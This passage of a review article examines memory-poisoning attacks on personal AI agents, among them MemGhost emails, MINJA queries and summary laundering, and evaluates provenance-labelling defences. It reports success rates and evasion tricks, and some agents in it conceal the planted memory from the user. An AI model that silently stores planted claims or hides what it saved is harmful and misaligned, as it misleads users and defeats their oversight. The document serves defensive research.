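- a file of notes for each day
- HEARTBEAT.md, with the jobs it should do on a schedule

OpenClaw gives the model the core files, such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, at the start of every session. A false line in one of them therefore reaches the model even when the conversation is about something else. A false line in an old daily file reaches the model only if the assistant looks it up.

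The assistant works in the foreground when the user sends a request and reads the reply. It works in the background when a timer starts it, and usually contacts the user only if something needs attention. In both modes, the chat window doesn't show the steps in between, including edits to the memory files. Maya could read the files, but Zhang and colleagues assume, probably rightly, that few users do.

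### Testing 56 false memories

For each test, the researchers put one malicious email among harmless ones in an inbox on their own mail server, and the assistant went through the inbox. They then started a new session without the email and asked a question related to the false memory. The attack counted as a full success only if the assistant saved the claim, gave no sign of it in its reply, and later acted on it. A language model judged the results.

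The team trained a model, MemGhost, to write the malicious emails, using 52 of its 108 cases for training and the other 56 for testing. MemGhost wrote one email per case and received no response from the assistant. In background mode, it succeeded in 49 of the 56 test cases (87.5 percent) against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 40 (71.4 percent) against an agent that the team built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

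The table gives the results for all six models. The two Sonnet models ran in the team's own agent and the others in OpenClaw.

| Model | Claim saved, background | Full success, background | Claim saved, foreground | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
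| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every false claim in the foreground, but it often revealed the attack by printing its reasoning in the chat. The researchers expect this to happen less often as models get better at working silently, which would make the attack harder to notice.

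Crude emails that just asked the assistant to save something and keep quiet about it never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A company that tests its assistant only with such emails could wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe.

Existing defenses did poorly against MemGhost. A filter that inspects incoming emails missed 92 percent of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the false claim in 49 percent of cases. A defense that reviews everything the agent did missed 93 percent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent of those on the Claude agent.

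An assistant that refuses to obey a malicious email may still save parts of it. The security company IronCore Labs tried to trick OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, into forwarding private emails. OpenClaw did not forward them, but it copied or summarized parts of the malicious emails in its daily notes.

### What the study did not test

Zhang and colleagues screened 200 candidate cases by writing each false memory directly into OpenClaw's files, and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behavior. The results therefore show how often an email can plant a false memory already known to affect the assistant, but not how often an arbitrary false memory would affect it.

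The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't involve a spam filter. The first author, Yechao Zhang, told The Hacker News that the team later sent its emails from an ordinary Gmail account to a Gmail inbox connected to OpenClaw. In more than half of cases, the assistant saved the claim without notifying the user, although Gmail blocked some versions or sent them to spam. The team had not yet published these results when The Hacker News added them to its article on July 16.

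Every test started with a fresh set of memory files. An assistant that someone has used for a year has many genuine notes, and one of them might contradict the false claim. The researchers also didn't follow an assistant over several weeks, during which it might rewrite or merge its notes.

They left out Anthropic's Claude Opus because it is more expensive. OpenClaw's developers told The Hacker News that a stronger model makes a difference, and pointed to a public contest in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running Opus 4.6. But the contest tested only for theft, and IronCore's experience suggests that an agent can resist theft and still save what it reads.

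OpenClaw's developers also objected that the study ignored their security advice. They tell users to send untrusted email to a separate reader agent, which has no access to memory, files or commands and passes a summary to the main agent. However, the reader agent could accurately summarize the stranger's email as "Maya's Zelle limit is now $10,000", and the main agent might save that to memory. Nobody has reported how often this would happen with MemGhost's emails.

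### Poisoning a shared memory with questions

An attacker with an account on the same system can plant false memories without sending an email. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary questions. The attack assumes that all of an agent's users share one memory.

One target was a hospital agent that answers questions about patients' records. It saves each question, with the reasoning it used to answer, as an example to follow later. The attacker asks questions that include a false claim, for example that patient A's data is now under patient B's number. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the saved examples and looks up patient B. Across three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions planted a false record, and the agents followed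 the false reasoning on 76.8 percent of later questions.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, objected that a hospital agent in daily use would have many genuine records. In their tests on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time when the memory was empty. With six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to 6.67 percent. It rose to 38 percent when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three.

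They tested only one pair of patients, and their agent searched its memory by comparing spelling, whereas Dong and colleagues' agents compared meaning. When Dong and colleagues had increased the number of other users' genuine questions from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent on one hospital database, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 percent on another, and it hardly changed for a shopping agent. The objection is therefore right about some agents, but it doesn't show that a full memory is a reliable defense.

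Genuine notes would protect Maya less than they protect the hospital. They weaken MINJA by taking up the few places in the search results, but OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md in every session, so a false line in that file doesn't need a place in the results.

### Four routes into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied how agents come to save things in the first place. They describe four routes:

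- The agent reads an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it decides that something it has read is useful.
- A session ends or grows too long, and the agent condenses it into notes.
- The agent completes an unfamiliar task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

A filter that looks for commands can help only when the malicious text contains one. On the other routes, the agent itself decides what to save, and a plain false statement may be enough. Dash and colleagues write that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and storing it in memory.

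The two agents tested were OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source assistant, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Both have the first three routes, and Hermes also has the fourth. This shows that the problem isn't limited to one product, but a test of two agents can't establish how many others have it.

On average, malicious text entered OpenClaw's memory in 34 percent of tests and Hermes's in 67 percent. Once there, it affected a later session 17 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the chance that the whole attack works:

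- OpenClaw: about 5 percent
- Hermes: about 43 percent

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's design. Hermes saves memories more readily and automatically loads them into every session, while they describe OpenClaw as retrieving memories only when the agent searches for them. But Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading its core files every time. The two descriptions may refer to different files or versions.

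The 5 percent figure is also far below the 87.5 percent that MemGhost achieved on OpenClaw. A model trained for the task wrote MemGhost's emails, the two studies used different language models, and Dash and colleagues marked much of their malicious text as untrusted. *Bad Memory* (2026) likewise found that attack success varies substantially between systems and models. A company therefore can't use a rate from either study as an estimate for its own assistant.

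### Would AWS's measures have caught it?

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends protecting agent memory with separate namespaces, signed records, access logs and alarms. Suppose Maya's assistant kept its memory in AWS's service and followed all of this advice.

A namespace is a named section of the memory store, such as /assistant/maya/preferences. AWS advises giving each agent a role that lists the namespaces it may use, so that the service rejects requests for any other. This would keep the false Zelle limit out of other people's memories, but the assistant would still save it in Maya's own namespace, where it is supposed to save things.

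Namespaces would do much more against MINJA, which depends on the attacker and the victim sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking questions. AWS also allows for deliberate sharing of information, such as product details that every support agent needs. A company can let those agents read the shared section and allow only one publishing program to write to it.

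AWS suggests signing sensitive records with HMAC, the method Azure uses for its storage links. The memory software signs each record when saving it and checks the signature when an agent reads it. Suppose Maya's memory correctly lists her limit as $2,000.

| Event | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes the figure to $10,000 in the database | Fails |
| The assistant reads the email and saves $10,000 | Passes |
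| An intruder deletes the record | No record to check |

An intruder who edits the database directly doesn't have the key, so they can't produce a matching signature. But the assistant saves its notes through the normal path, and the software signs whatever arrives that way. The false limit therefore has a valid signature, which stays valid until someone corrects the note.

On its page, AWS correctly recommends signatures for detecting records that somebody has altered outside the normal process. But in its list of benefits, it also claims that checking signatures "catches poisoning attempts" before they influence decisions. Checking signatures doesn't catch a false claim that the agent itself saved.

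AWS also recommends logging access to memory, and its service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. Neither would stop the assistant from saving the false note. The log would show that Maya's assistant saved a note at 9:02, as it does many times a day. Someone who already suspected the Zelle note could look up when it appeared, find the email the assistant had opened a minute earlier, and restore the old figure. The investigation would be quicker if each log entry also listed what the assistant had read that session.

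The alarm that AWS suggests for frequent writes would not go off, because the attack adds only one note. If the assistant normally saves 20 notes a day and the alarm is set at 100, the attack brings the total to 21. MINJA is easier to catch this way because it used 10 or 15 attack questions for each target and repeated them in several versions. But Dong and colleagues point out that several attackers could split the work to stay under a limit.

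None of the four measures checks whether a new memory is true or who first made the claim. AWS covers checking new memories on a separate page.

### Asking the user before saving

Zhang and colleagues recommend that an agent ask the user before it saves anything sensitive, but they didn't test this. OpenClaw's developers told The Hacker News that they were considering such prompts for outside content.

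Maya would probably reject the Zelle note if she saw its exact text and the sender's address. The memory software should display the request, because an assistant misled by an email may describe the change misleadingly. The software should also give her a separate button to answer with, instead of accepting a "yes" in the chat. In Dash and colleagues' tests, one type of attack used the user's later "yes" to something else as permission to save. It got malicious text into OpenClaw's memory 68 percent of the time and into Hermes's 76 percent of the time.

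Confirming 20 notes a day at ten seconds each takes Maya just over three minutes. The larger problem is that she'd see more than 7,000 requests a year and would soon approve them out of habit, as a lab's overworked reviewers would. The software could instead ask only about notes the assistant makes after opening outside content.

The security company Forcepoint proposes holding a new memory for confirmation if it conflicts with an old one, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Forcepoint would also give extra weight to anything about payments or security contacts. The conflict check would catch the Zelle claim only if the assistant had already saved the true limit.

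An assistant that works overnight can't ask the user to approve what it saves to memory. The software can hold each new note until morning, which does no harm if the note is about Maya's taste in restaurants. But suppose an airline's email moves her flight from 9 a.m. to 6 a.m., and a separate job runs at midnight to book her taxi. If the new time is still waiting for her approval, the job will use the old one and the taxi will come three hours late.

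An automatic check avoids the wait but may be unreliable. Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score each new memory for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, their system rejected all 23 candidates. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports a better result from combining a policy on what to save with a check when the agent retrieves a memory. This greatly reduced the success of a different memory attack while keeping the agent useful.

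### Making the core files read-only

Maya could let her assistant read AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md but not change them. This would prevent an email from altering the standing instructions, where a false line could affect everything the assistant does. But the assistant could still write the Zelle claim in its daily notes.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would often be enough for the attacker. In one test, they replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database called Mem0, and the attack still succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in background mode. The assistant had to retrieve the false claim when a relevant question came up, and a claim about payment limits matters only when Maya asks about payments. Those tests also started from a clean setup, so genuine records might have lowered the rate.

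If the core files are read-only, Maya has to add lasting preferences herself. A looser rule would block changes to the core files only after the assistant has opened outside content in that session. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy, and it has the drawback he complained about, because an assistant that starts every session by reading email could never update its core files.

### Notifying the user of each write

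With notices, the assistant tells Maya about a new memory after saving it, so background work can continue without her. In the closest test of this idea, by Zhang and colleagues, the user asked the assistant to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack's rate of full success in the foreground fell from 75 percent to 1.8 percent.

Most of that fall came from exposing the attack rather than preventing it. OpenClaw still saved the false claim in 67.9 percent of cases, and the claim affected later answers in 48.2 percent. Maya would usually have had a warning, but she'd have had to delete the note herself. The assistant's own report is also unreliable. With Sonnet 4.5, the reply concealed the attack in 25 percent of cases even though the user had asked. The memory software can report changes more reliably by comparing the files before and after each session and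 showing Maya the difference.

Frequent notices defeat the purpose of an assistant that works quietly in the background. A summary every evening would interrupt Maya less, but if the assistant saves the false limit at 9:02 a.m. and the summary arrives at 6 p.m., the assistant can use the false limit for almost nine hours. The software could keep the assistant from using new notes until it has sent the summary, but that protects Maya only if she reads the summary, and she may not while she is on vacation.

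Expiry dates would limit the damage from a notice Maya misses. Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, recommends them, along with explicit authorization, in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. If notes from background sessions expired after 30 days unless she confirmed them, the false Zelle limit would disappear within a month. But it would still have been there two weeks after the email, when she asked about paying her builder. The assistant would also forget true things she never confirmed.

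## Labels that record where a memory came from

A signature on one of Maya's notes shows that her assistant saved it, but not where its content came from. Several systems published in 2026 also record the origin. They label each memory when the assistant saves it and check the label before the assistant acts on it.

### How a summary loses its origin

When an assistant saves an email to memory, a language model usually condenses it, and the condensed note may leave out the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to resume a workflow called PM-A011 when setting up monitors. The model saves this as "user workflow memory," and from then on it looks like the user's own habit.

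In one experiment, six open models wrote notes from outside content without being asked to keep track of sources. In 96 attacks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, between 95.8 and 100 percent of the notes presented the outside content as the user's history or an established procedure. Far fewer, 5 to 49 percent depending on the model, led to the harmful action in a later task, but the others remained in memory with a false origin.

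Asking the model to mention the source in the note didn't help. In a separate set of 30 attacks on one small model, 29 succeeded with such notes and 26 without them. The label therefore has to be outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it, and a program has to enforce it.

### Taking the lowest level

Suppose the memory software uses three levels: 3 for what Maya says, 2 for approved tools such as her calendar, and 1 for email and web pages. A note gets the lowest level among its sources:

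level(note) = min(levels of its sources)

Maya tells the assistant that she will pay her builder $8,000 when the roof is finished. An email that claims to be from the builder gives a new bank account. The assistant combines the two in one note, "Pay the builder $8,000 to the account ending 4471 when the roof is done." Its level is

min(3, 1) = 1

and a payment requires level 3, so the software refuses to send the money on the strength of this note. If the assistant later copies the note into a monthly budget, the budget is at level 1 too. This is Biba's low-water-mark rule with the label on the note instead of the program, so the assistant can keep working after it reads an email.

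### Entries, keys and parents in MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a memory system around this rule and published it in May. Besides its text, each entry in MemLineage contains:

- the writer, which can be the user, the agent, a tool or an outside source
- digests of the source material and of everything the model had in view
- a trust level
- a list of parents, the earlier entries that were in view when the agent wrote this one, with a weight for each
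- the time and the writer's signature

Every user, agent and tool has its own signing key. Each signature covers an entry's text, trust level and parents, so nobody can relabel the entry without stealing a key. A Merkle tree like the one in Atlas protects the log of entries.

The parent links form a lineage graph that connects each note to everything it came from. MemLineage numbers its levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and gives each note the highest number among its sources. This has the same effect as taking the lowest level in Maya's example.

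A weight between 0 and 1 estimates how much a parent influenced the new note, and a parent counts only if its weight is above a threshold. The simplest method gives every entry in view a weight of 1. A second method has another language model score each parent, so that an email the agent glanced at doesn't lower the level of an unrelated note. (A third reads the model's internal attention values, but Ouyang and Hou haven't tested it.)

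They prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted source to a note has a weight above the threshold, the note is labelled untrusted, however long the chain. This is because each link passes the label to the next entry. The proof assumes that the software recorded every link and gave it a high enough weight, and that nobody has stolen a signing key or taken over the machine.

### The check before a sensitive action

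Before the agent sends money, emails someone or runs code, MemLineage reads the labels of the notes in the agent's prompt rather than relying on the agent's report of which notes it used. It then checks each detail of the action separately. In the builder's case, the amount came from Maya, but the account number came from the email.

The software can refuse the payment, ask Maya, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace the untrusted detail with a trusted one. For example, if Maya's bank has a genuine bill from the builder, the software can send the payment to the account number on that bill.

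Checking an action's details separately allows many legitimate actions that a blanket rule would block. Ouyang and Hou wrote 13 requests that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A rule that refused every action with untrusted text in view allowed none of them to be completed. Checking the details separately allowed nine to be completed and blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

### What the experiments measured

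The main experiment used three scripted attacks. The first planted an entry without a registered key, the second planted an entry under the agent's own key, and the third had the agent summarize untrusted text and save the summary as its own note. All three worked on an undefended memory. Signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three. A system that withheld all memories also stopped all three, but it blocked the four harmless tasks that MemLineage allowed.

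The script gives the same result every time, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed but does not measure how often it would work with a real model. In small live tests, an agent summarized an outside document in one session and could act on the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs, and the agent with MemLineage never did. With so few runs, the true rate for the agent with MemLineage could still be as high as 16 percent.

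Ouyang and Hou also tried six attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Only one worked on the undefended agent, so they told the agent to trust whatever its tools returned, and then all six worked. None worked with MemLineage in either version. The more trusting agent completed two of its six tasks when MemLineage refused bad payments, and four when MemLineage replaced the untrusted details. But the benchmark supplied the trusted bills for those replacements. AgentDojo also has no long-term memory, so these runs tested the check on actions and not the lineage graph.

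The overhead is small compared with a call to a large model, which typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Saving an entry takes about 0.21 milliseconds, verifying one takes 0.08, and checking and labeling eight retrieved entries takes 0.72. These figures exclude the extra model call for each saved note when a second model scores the parents.

### How a link can disappear

The scoring method can lose a label gradually. Suppose the scoring model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30 percent less than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of

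0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label reaches the fourth note but not the fifth. MemLineage treats a note with no strong parent as trusted, so the fifth note could authorize a payment. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but spreads it to more notes that the email barely influenced.

Ouyang and Hou tested this case and two others that an attacker who knows the system might try. In one, the agent saved a note without listing the untrusted parent. In the other, trusted parents had high weights and the attacker's text had a weight of only 0.2. In all three, a harmful action got past the default settings. An email could also include text meant to make the scoring model give it a low weight. MemLineage passes the email to that model as quoted data to make this harder, but its designers acknowledge that some risk remains.

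Stricter settings blocked all three cases. One of these settings blocks any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parents, so it would also block an instruction that Maya dictated herself. She would have to confirm the instruction again at the time of the action.

### Origin-bound authority

Louck argues that a lineage system is unsafe if rewriting a note can break the link to its source. In June 2026, Louck proposed a design called origin-bound authority, in which the software labels content according to the channel it arrived through, and rewording the content can never make its label more trusted. Content from email and web pages can't authorize anything. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if its input was, so an attacker can't make an account number trusted by having the assistant look it up in a trusted address book that repeats whatever it receives.

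Two independent trusted sources can raise a label by confirming the value. For the builder's account, they might be Maya's bank and a business registry. Two services from the same company, or two that copy the same database, count as one source. If two independent sources don't confirm the value, Maya can authorize the action herself, but her approval works once and covers only that tool, account and amount.

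Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a simplified system. The system had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. Under a rule that relied on a note's text or a breakable link, the checker found a sequence in which an attacker wrote a note and the agent paraphrased it, then acted on it. With labels fixed by origin, the checker covered all 3,270 reachable states and found no such sequence. A further argument, partly machine-checked and partly done by hand, extends the result to any number of notes and sessions.

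The proof assumes that every label is correct when it is written. It also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the rule that permits an action in the simplified system is the same as the safety condition. The harder problem in a real assistant is knowing which note a value came from, especially if the model pieces an account number together from several notes. Louck lists this problem as unsolved.

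In tests with eight commercial and open models, laundering attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time without a defense, 47 percent with Louck's own version of a lineage system, and never with origin-bound authority. Origin-bound authority also blocked all the attacks on Mem0, the searchable database that MemGhost's emails got into.

The 47 percent is weak evidence against MemLineage because Louck's version assumes that summarizing a note drops the link to its source, while MemLineage's simplest setting links a summary to everything in view. When Louck made the lineage system treat unclear origins as untrusted, the success rate of attacks that used summaries fell from 78 percent to zero. Attacks that passed through a trusted tool still succeeded 74 percent of the time, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

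### PPMF and SAFE-Mem

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed PPMF, a "provenance firewall". It labels each claim that an action depends on, such as a recipient or a web address, with one of six levels: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Reading a page requires only the external level, and opening a saved workflow requires user history. Sending messages, buying things and changing passwords require the user's confirmation. A remark Maya made months ago could therefore help the assistant find her builder's account but couldn't authorize a payment to it.

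Only a recorded event can raise a label. If Maya presses a button to approve a payment, the software records who approved it, the recipient and the kind of action. The assistant can't create such a record by writing "user-confirmed" in a note. Xu and colleagues sketch a proof that outside content can't authorize a risky action on its own. The proof assumes that the software correctly records sources, confirmations and risks, and matches each action to the right memories.

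PPMF allowed none of 629 attacks adapted from recorded agent runs. This result was almost inevitable, because PPMF reads confirmation records, which every legitimate task had and every attack lacked.

SAFE-Mem, which Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, presented in October, gives each claim three labels. The kind is what the claim would do if the assistant accepted it: describe something, state a fact about someone, express a preference, set a rule or grant a permission, in rising order. The authority is the highest kind its source can establish. The scope is the person it can speak for. A claim counts as

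level(claim) = min(kind, authority)

Suppose an email states that Maya lets her assistant pay Acme Roofing without asking her. The claim is a permission, but an email is only authorized to supply descriptions, so the claim counts as a description. The assistant can tell Maya what the email said about Acme, but SAFE-Mem withholds the claim when she asks the assistant to pay Acme.

A memory's label rises only when the user asks the assistant to remember something, and only for the content the request covers. If Maya says "keep the paint colors in this document," the colors get the label "preference," but a payment rule in the same document keeps the label "description."

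Li and colleagues prove that outside content that no user has endorsed can never count as more than a description, no matter how it is worded or how many copies an attacker plants. The proof assumes that the records of how content arrived are correct. Its practical value also depends on how well a language model judges what kind of claim each request needs. GPT-5.6-terra matched human labels 94 percent of the time on whether a request needed more than a description.

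| System | What it labels | Who can raise a label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Each note | Nobody, but the user may approve an action | Proof about unbroken links, scripted attacks, small live tests |
| Origin-bound authority | Each note and tool output | Two independent trusted sources, or the user for one action | Model checking, tests on eight models |
| PPMF | Each claim behind an action | The user, through a recorded confirmation | Proof sketch, attacks adapted from agent runs |
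| SAFE-Mem | Each claim's kind, authority and scope | The user, by asking the assistant to remember it | Proof about outside content, attacks on four models |

### When most of memory is untrusted

Labels that only fall can make most of an assistant's memory unusable. Suppose Maya's assistant has eight notes in view whenever it writes a new one, and one note in ten has an untrusted source. If the eight are a random selection, the chance that the new note becomes untrusted is

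1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 percent

If three in ten notes are untrusted, the chance is 94 percent. Maya's own instructions then lose their authority because an old newsletter happened to be in the context.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by running three of the systems against the same attacks. They used both MPBench, a benchmark from Dash and colleagues' study of how memories form, and the hospital agent targeted through shared memory in the MINJA attack. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini.

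| Defense | MPBench attacks that worked | Requests to remember that worked | MINJA attacks carried out | Useful hospital memories removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 0% |
| MemLineage | 45.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 0% |
| Origin-bound authority | 2.4% | 9.6% | 0% | 70.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 85.9% | 0% | 2.0% |

Origin-bound authority stopped the most attacks but made the assistant forget nine in ten things users asked it to remember, because most of those requests arrived with outside content. SAFE-Mem avoids this by processing the user's sentences separately from the email or document that came with them.

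MemLineage barely reduced the MPBench attacks because it checks actions and MPBench mostly scores answers. The hospital attacker was a legitimate user, and MemLineage's labels don't record whom a source can speak for, as SAFE-Mem's scope label does. The agent using SAFE-Mem still wrote code to look up the wrong patient for 72.4 percent of the questions, but the check on tool calls blocked all of that code. Without the scope label, 44.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The hospital percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions, so the attacks may have succeeded more often with MemLineage than with no defense by chance.

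This comparison comes from SAFE-Mem's designers, who had to adapt the competing systems. They applied Louck's rule to everything the assistant remembers, although Louck designed it to restrict only actions with consequences. When they applied it only to security-relevant details, 39.4 percent of attacks succeeded. In Louck's own tests, the rule blocked no legitimate actions, but each of those actions was supported by two trusted sources.

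### Raising a label safely

The assistant has to be able to use some outside information, or it could never pay a bill that arrived by email. When Louck removed the rule that lets two trusted sources raise a label, no attacks got through, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 96 to 77 percent. The assistant has to ask Maya when an action doesn't have two independent sources, and Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often everyday actions have them.

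The sources can also be compromised. In Louck's tests with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two succeeded 67 percent of the time. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks. When the two sources belonged to the same company, the attacker got past a simple count of sources but not past the rule that treats them as one source.

Users can also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick someone into giving a real confirmation. Li and colleagues concede that if an assistant suggests remembering a web page's recommendation and the user agrees, the recommendation gains the user's authority.

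SAFE-Mem did better against attackers who tried to raise a label without the user. Li and colleagues rewrote every MPBench attack in four ways, such as signing an email with the account owner's name or adding a fake request to remember its contents. On three models, the most effective rewrite raised the attacks' success rate against an undefended agent by 8 to 20 percentage points, but no rewrite raised the rate against SAFE-Mem by more than 1.4 percentage points. They also attached malicious text to genuine requests to remember something. SAFE-Mem usually raised the label of what the user wanted saved, and it did not raise the label of the malicious text in any of 498 cases. But these rewrites used fixed templates, and an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the system's responses might do better.

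### False facts in ordinary answers

A label that blocks payments may not prevent a wrong answer. When Maya asks whether she can send her builder $8,000, MemLineage and PPMF would let the assistant use the stranger's claim about her Zelle limit, because answering a question isn't a sensitive action. Louck found that untrusted notes often biased answers under every defense tested, including origin-bound authority, and recommends showing the user where such information came from. An answer such as "According to an email from an unknown sender, your limit is $10,000" would at least give Maya a reason to check.

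SAFE-Mem should withhold the claim here, because Maya is asking for a fact about herself and an email can only describe such a fact, not establish it. But MPBench also has 2,607 harmless cases in which an email or document only suggests something about the user, and SAFE-Mem's agents still presented the suggestion as fact about half the time, compared with 54 to 65 percent for undefended agents.

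None of these labels would help with a false claim that needs no special authority. If Maya asks what a website charges for roof tiles and the website lists the wrong price, the assistant will report the price as listed. Li and colleagues suggest adding a defense that examines a memory's content, because its origin alone can't show whether it is true.

### If the source record is wrong

All four systems depend on the software correctly recording how content arrived. If Maya pastes the stranger's email into the chat to ask about it, the text arrives through her own channel, and the software could label it as something she said. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the same problem occurs on a larger scale, because everything the tool returns gets a trusted label.

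Xu and colleagues corrupted some of PPMF's records and measured the effect. When they deleted the source from 20 percent of the records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that worked fell to 81.4 percent, because PPMF treats an unknown source as untrusted. When they forged confirmations for 10 percent of the records, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10 percent of risky actions as harmless, 11.2 percent of attacks succeeded. In these last two tests, attacks succeeded about as often as the records were false, so PPMF's other checks did little to catch false labels.

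To protect the records, they recommend append-only logs, signed confirmations and regular audits of the risk labels. Louck would authenticate each channel, for instance by having tools sign their responses, and watch for a channel that suddenly produces unusually many trusted notes. If that happens, someone has to find out which notes are false and what the assistant based on them.

### Removing everything that came from a bad source

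The lineage graph can also be used after an attack. Suppose Maya learns in May that the email about the builder's account was fake. With the parent lists that MemLineage keeps, the software could clean up in four steps:

1. It finds every entry whose source digest matches the email.
2. It finds every entry that lists one of those as a parent, then every entry that lists one of these, and continues until it finds no more.
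3. It hides all of them from the assistant.
4. It rebuilds the mixed notes from their remaining parents.

In this case, it finds the payment note, the monthly budget and a summary of the budget. It rebuilds the payment note from Maya's own statement, so the note keeps the $8,000 and the condition about the roof but no longer contains the account number.

Without the graph, Maya's best option is to restore the memory as it was before the email arrived. If the assistant saves 20 notes a day and she discovers the fraud after two weeks, restoring deletes 280 notes, only three of which came from the email. With the graph, she can also find paraphrases that a text search would miss, such as a note that says only "use the builder's new account."

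The cleanup should follow weak links as well as strong ones. If a note wrongly counts as a descendant of the email, the cost is a short review, but a missed note can send money to a thief. The list can get long, however. If each note is in view when the assistant writes three others, a single email has

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

descendants after four generations, and most of them may have nothing to do with the builder. The weights are useful here, because the software can put the most strongly influenced notes at the top of the list. An entry saved without its parents won't be on the list at all. The digest of what the model had in view can help confirm a suspicion about such an entry, but it doesn't reveal the text.

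When MemLineage deletes an entry, it adds a signed marker, called a tombstone, that identifies the entry and the reason for deleting it. The original record remains in the log, so an investigator can see what the cleanup removed. The log contains only a digest of the entry's identifier and signature, so the software could in principle erase the entry's text if privacy law required it. Ouyang and Hou describe the parent lists and tombstones but don't report testing a cleanup.

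Removing notes doesn't undo actions the assistant has already taken based on them. Louck's design logs every decision to allow or refuse an action. If the log also listed the notes used in each decision, the software could search for payments based on the fake email, and Maya could ask her bank to stop them.
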